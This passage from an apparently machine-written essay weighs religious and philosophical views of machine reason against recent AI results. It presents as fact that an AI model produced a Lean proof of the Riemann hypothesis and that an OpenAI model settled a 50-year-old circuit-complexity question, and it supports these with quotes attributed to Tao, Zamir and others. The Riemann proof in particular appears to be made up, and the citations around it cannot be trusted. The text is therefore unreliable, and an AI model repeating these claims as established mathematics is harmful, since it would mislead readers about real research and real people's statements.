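Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University then noticed a result in the paper that OpenAI had not announced. One step shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list grows faster than the list does. Researchers had looked for a bound of this kind since the early 1970s, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir told reporters it was unclear whether anyone on the OpenAI team had noticed the bound's significance. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he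 suggests that the bound may matter more than the theorem it helped prove.

The machine produced the result and people recognised its value. This fits Žalec's picture of the master and the slave, but it is weak evidence. As far as reported, nobody asked the model which part of its paper mattered most, and mathematicians sometimes miss the best part of their own papers too.

### Whether anyone understood the proof

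No one yet fully understands the Riemann proof, including Alpöge, who admitted to a limited grasp of some of its mathematics. There is no version written for people to read. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he cheerfully conceded that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the method to strip mining. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so what AI has produced is not really a proof. They note that mathematicians' proofs are often full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes.

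Lean checks that each of 17 million lines follows from earlier ones without grasping anything. If step-by-step reasoning is possible without intellect, this would be an example, and a follower of Aquinas might describe it in similar terms.

Whether Alpöge's files count as a proof is partly a matter of words. They establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which mathematicians had wanted to know for 167 years, but they don't yet explain why it is true, which mathematicians wanted to know at least as much. Giving that explanation is also a performance, and De Toffoli and Duede's argument doesn't rule out a machine doing it later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the reasoning in the files a great deal, and a machine that wrote a clear account of it would meet De Toffoli and Duede's demand.

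The proof causes more trouble for the usual religious account of clever machines. Aquinas credited a hound's apparent reasoning to the God who made the hound, and the Vatican likewise calls AI a product of human intelligence. When a calculator multiplies, we can point to an engineer who knows how to multiply, but no human being had the understanding behind this proof. A believer can say without contradiction that the understanding was spread among thousands of mathematicians whose work Claude learned from, none of whom could have combined it, or that God alone understood the proof when the machine wrote it out. But if products of human intelligence can go beyond what any human being understands, calling AI such a product sets no limit on what it can do.

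### Olah on introspection

Some researchers look for evidence inside the models instead of in their answers. In his speech at the Vatican, Olah said that his team keeps finding structures that mirror results from human neuroscience, "evidence of introspection", and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He added, "I don't know what that means".

He named no experiments, though Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, had published some in October 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that went with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the most effective injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It hardly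 ever reported an injected thought when there was none. In some successful trials it reported one before writing about the concept, so it could not simply have inferred the answer from its own text. Lindsey called the ability unreliable and did not conclude that the model was conscious.

A rate of 20 per cent leaves sceptics room for other explanations. The injected pattern makes words related to the concept more likely, so a model may detect only that something is odd and still name the concept. Its training data also includes millions of descriptions of introspection, from which it has learned how such reports usually read. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* treats the remark as typical of the company's brand, which is a good reason to be wary of the company's motives but not an argument against the experiment.

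If the results hold up and later models do much better, they would count against Menuge's expectation that machines lack insight into their own activity, provided that by insight he meant an ability to report correctly on it. He probably meant more. A dashboard warning light depends reliably on the oil pressure, but nobody thinks the car is aware of its oil. The experiment can't settle the disagreement between the believer, who will say that Claude has a very elaborate warning light, and the naturalist, who will ask what else introspection could be.

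### Whether success counts as evidence

Strong machine performance does not refute the claim that machines cannot possess reason when that claim rests on doctrine or on Ross's argument, since neither depends on machines doing badly. But Descartes treated a machine's failures as a sign that it lacked understanding, and Rabbi Zeira did the same when the golem stayed silent. Anyone who counts such failures as evidence that a machine lacks reason must also count success as some evidence that it has reason.

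Suppose a believer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that machines can reason. She expects a machine with reason to pass some hard test 90 per cent of the time, and one without it to pass 30 per cent of the time. A failure would lower her estimate to about 1.6 per cent, and a pass would raise it to 25 per cent. If she accepts a failure as evidence against machine reason, she must also accept a pass as evidence for it.

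She can avoid both by deciding that a machine without reason would also pass 90 per cent of the time, given enough human writing to learn from. Her estimate then stays at 10 per cent whether the machine passes or fails. Many believers now take something like this view, and it is reasonable. But it means giving up the performance claim, since she now expects mindless machines to do as well as thinking ones on that test and has no evident reason to expect otherwise on the next.
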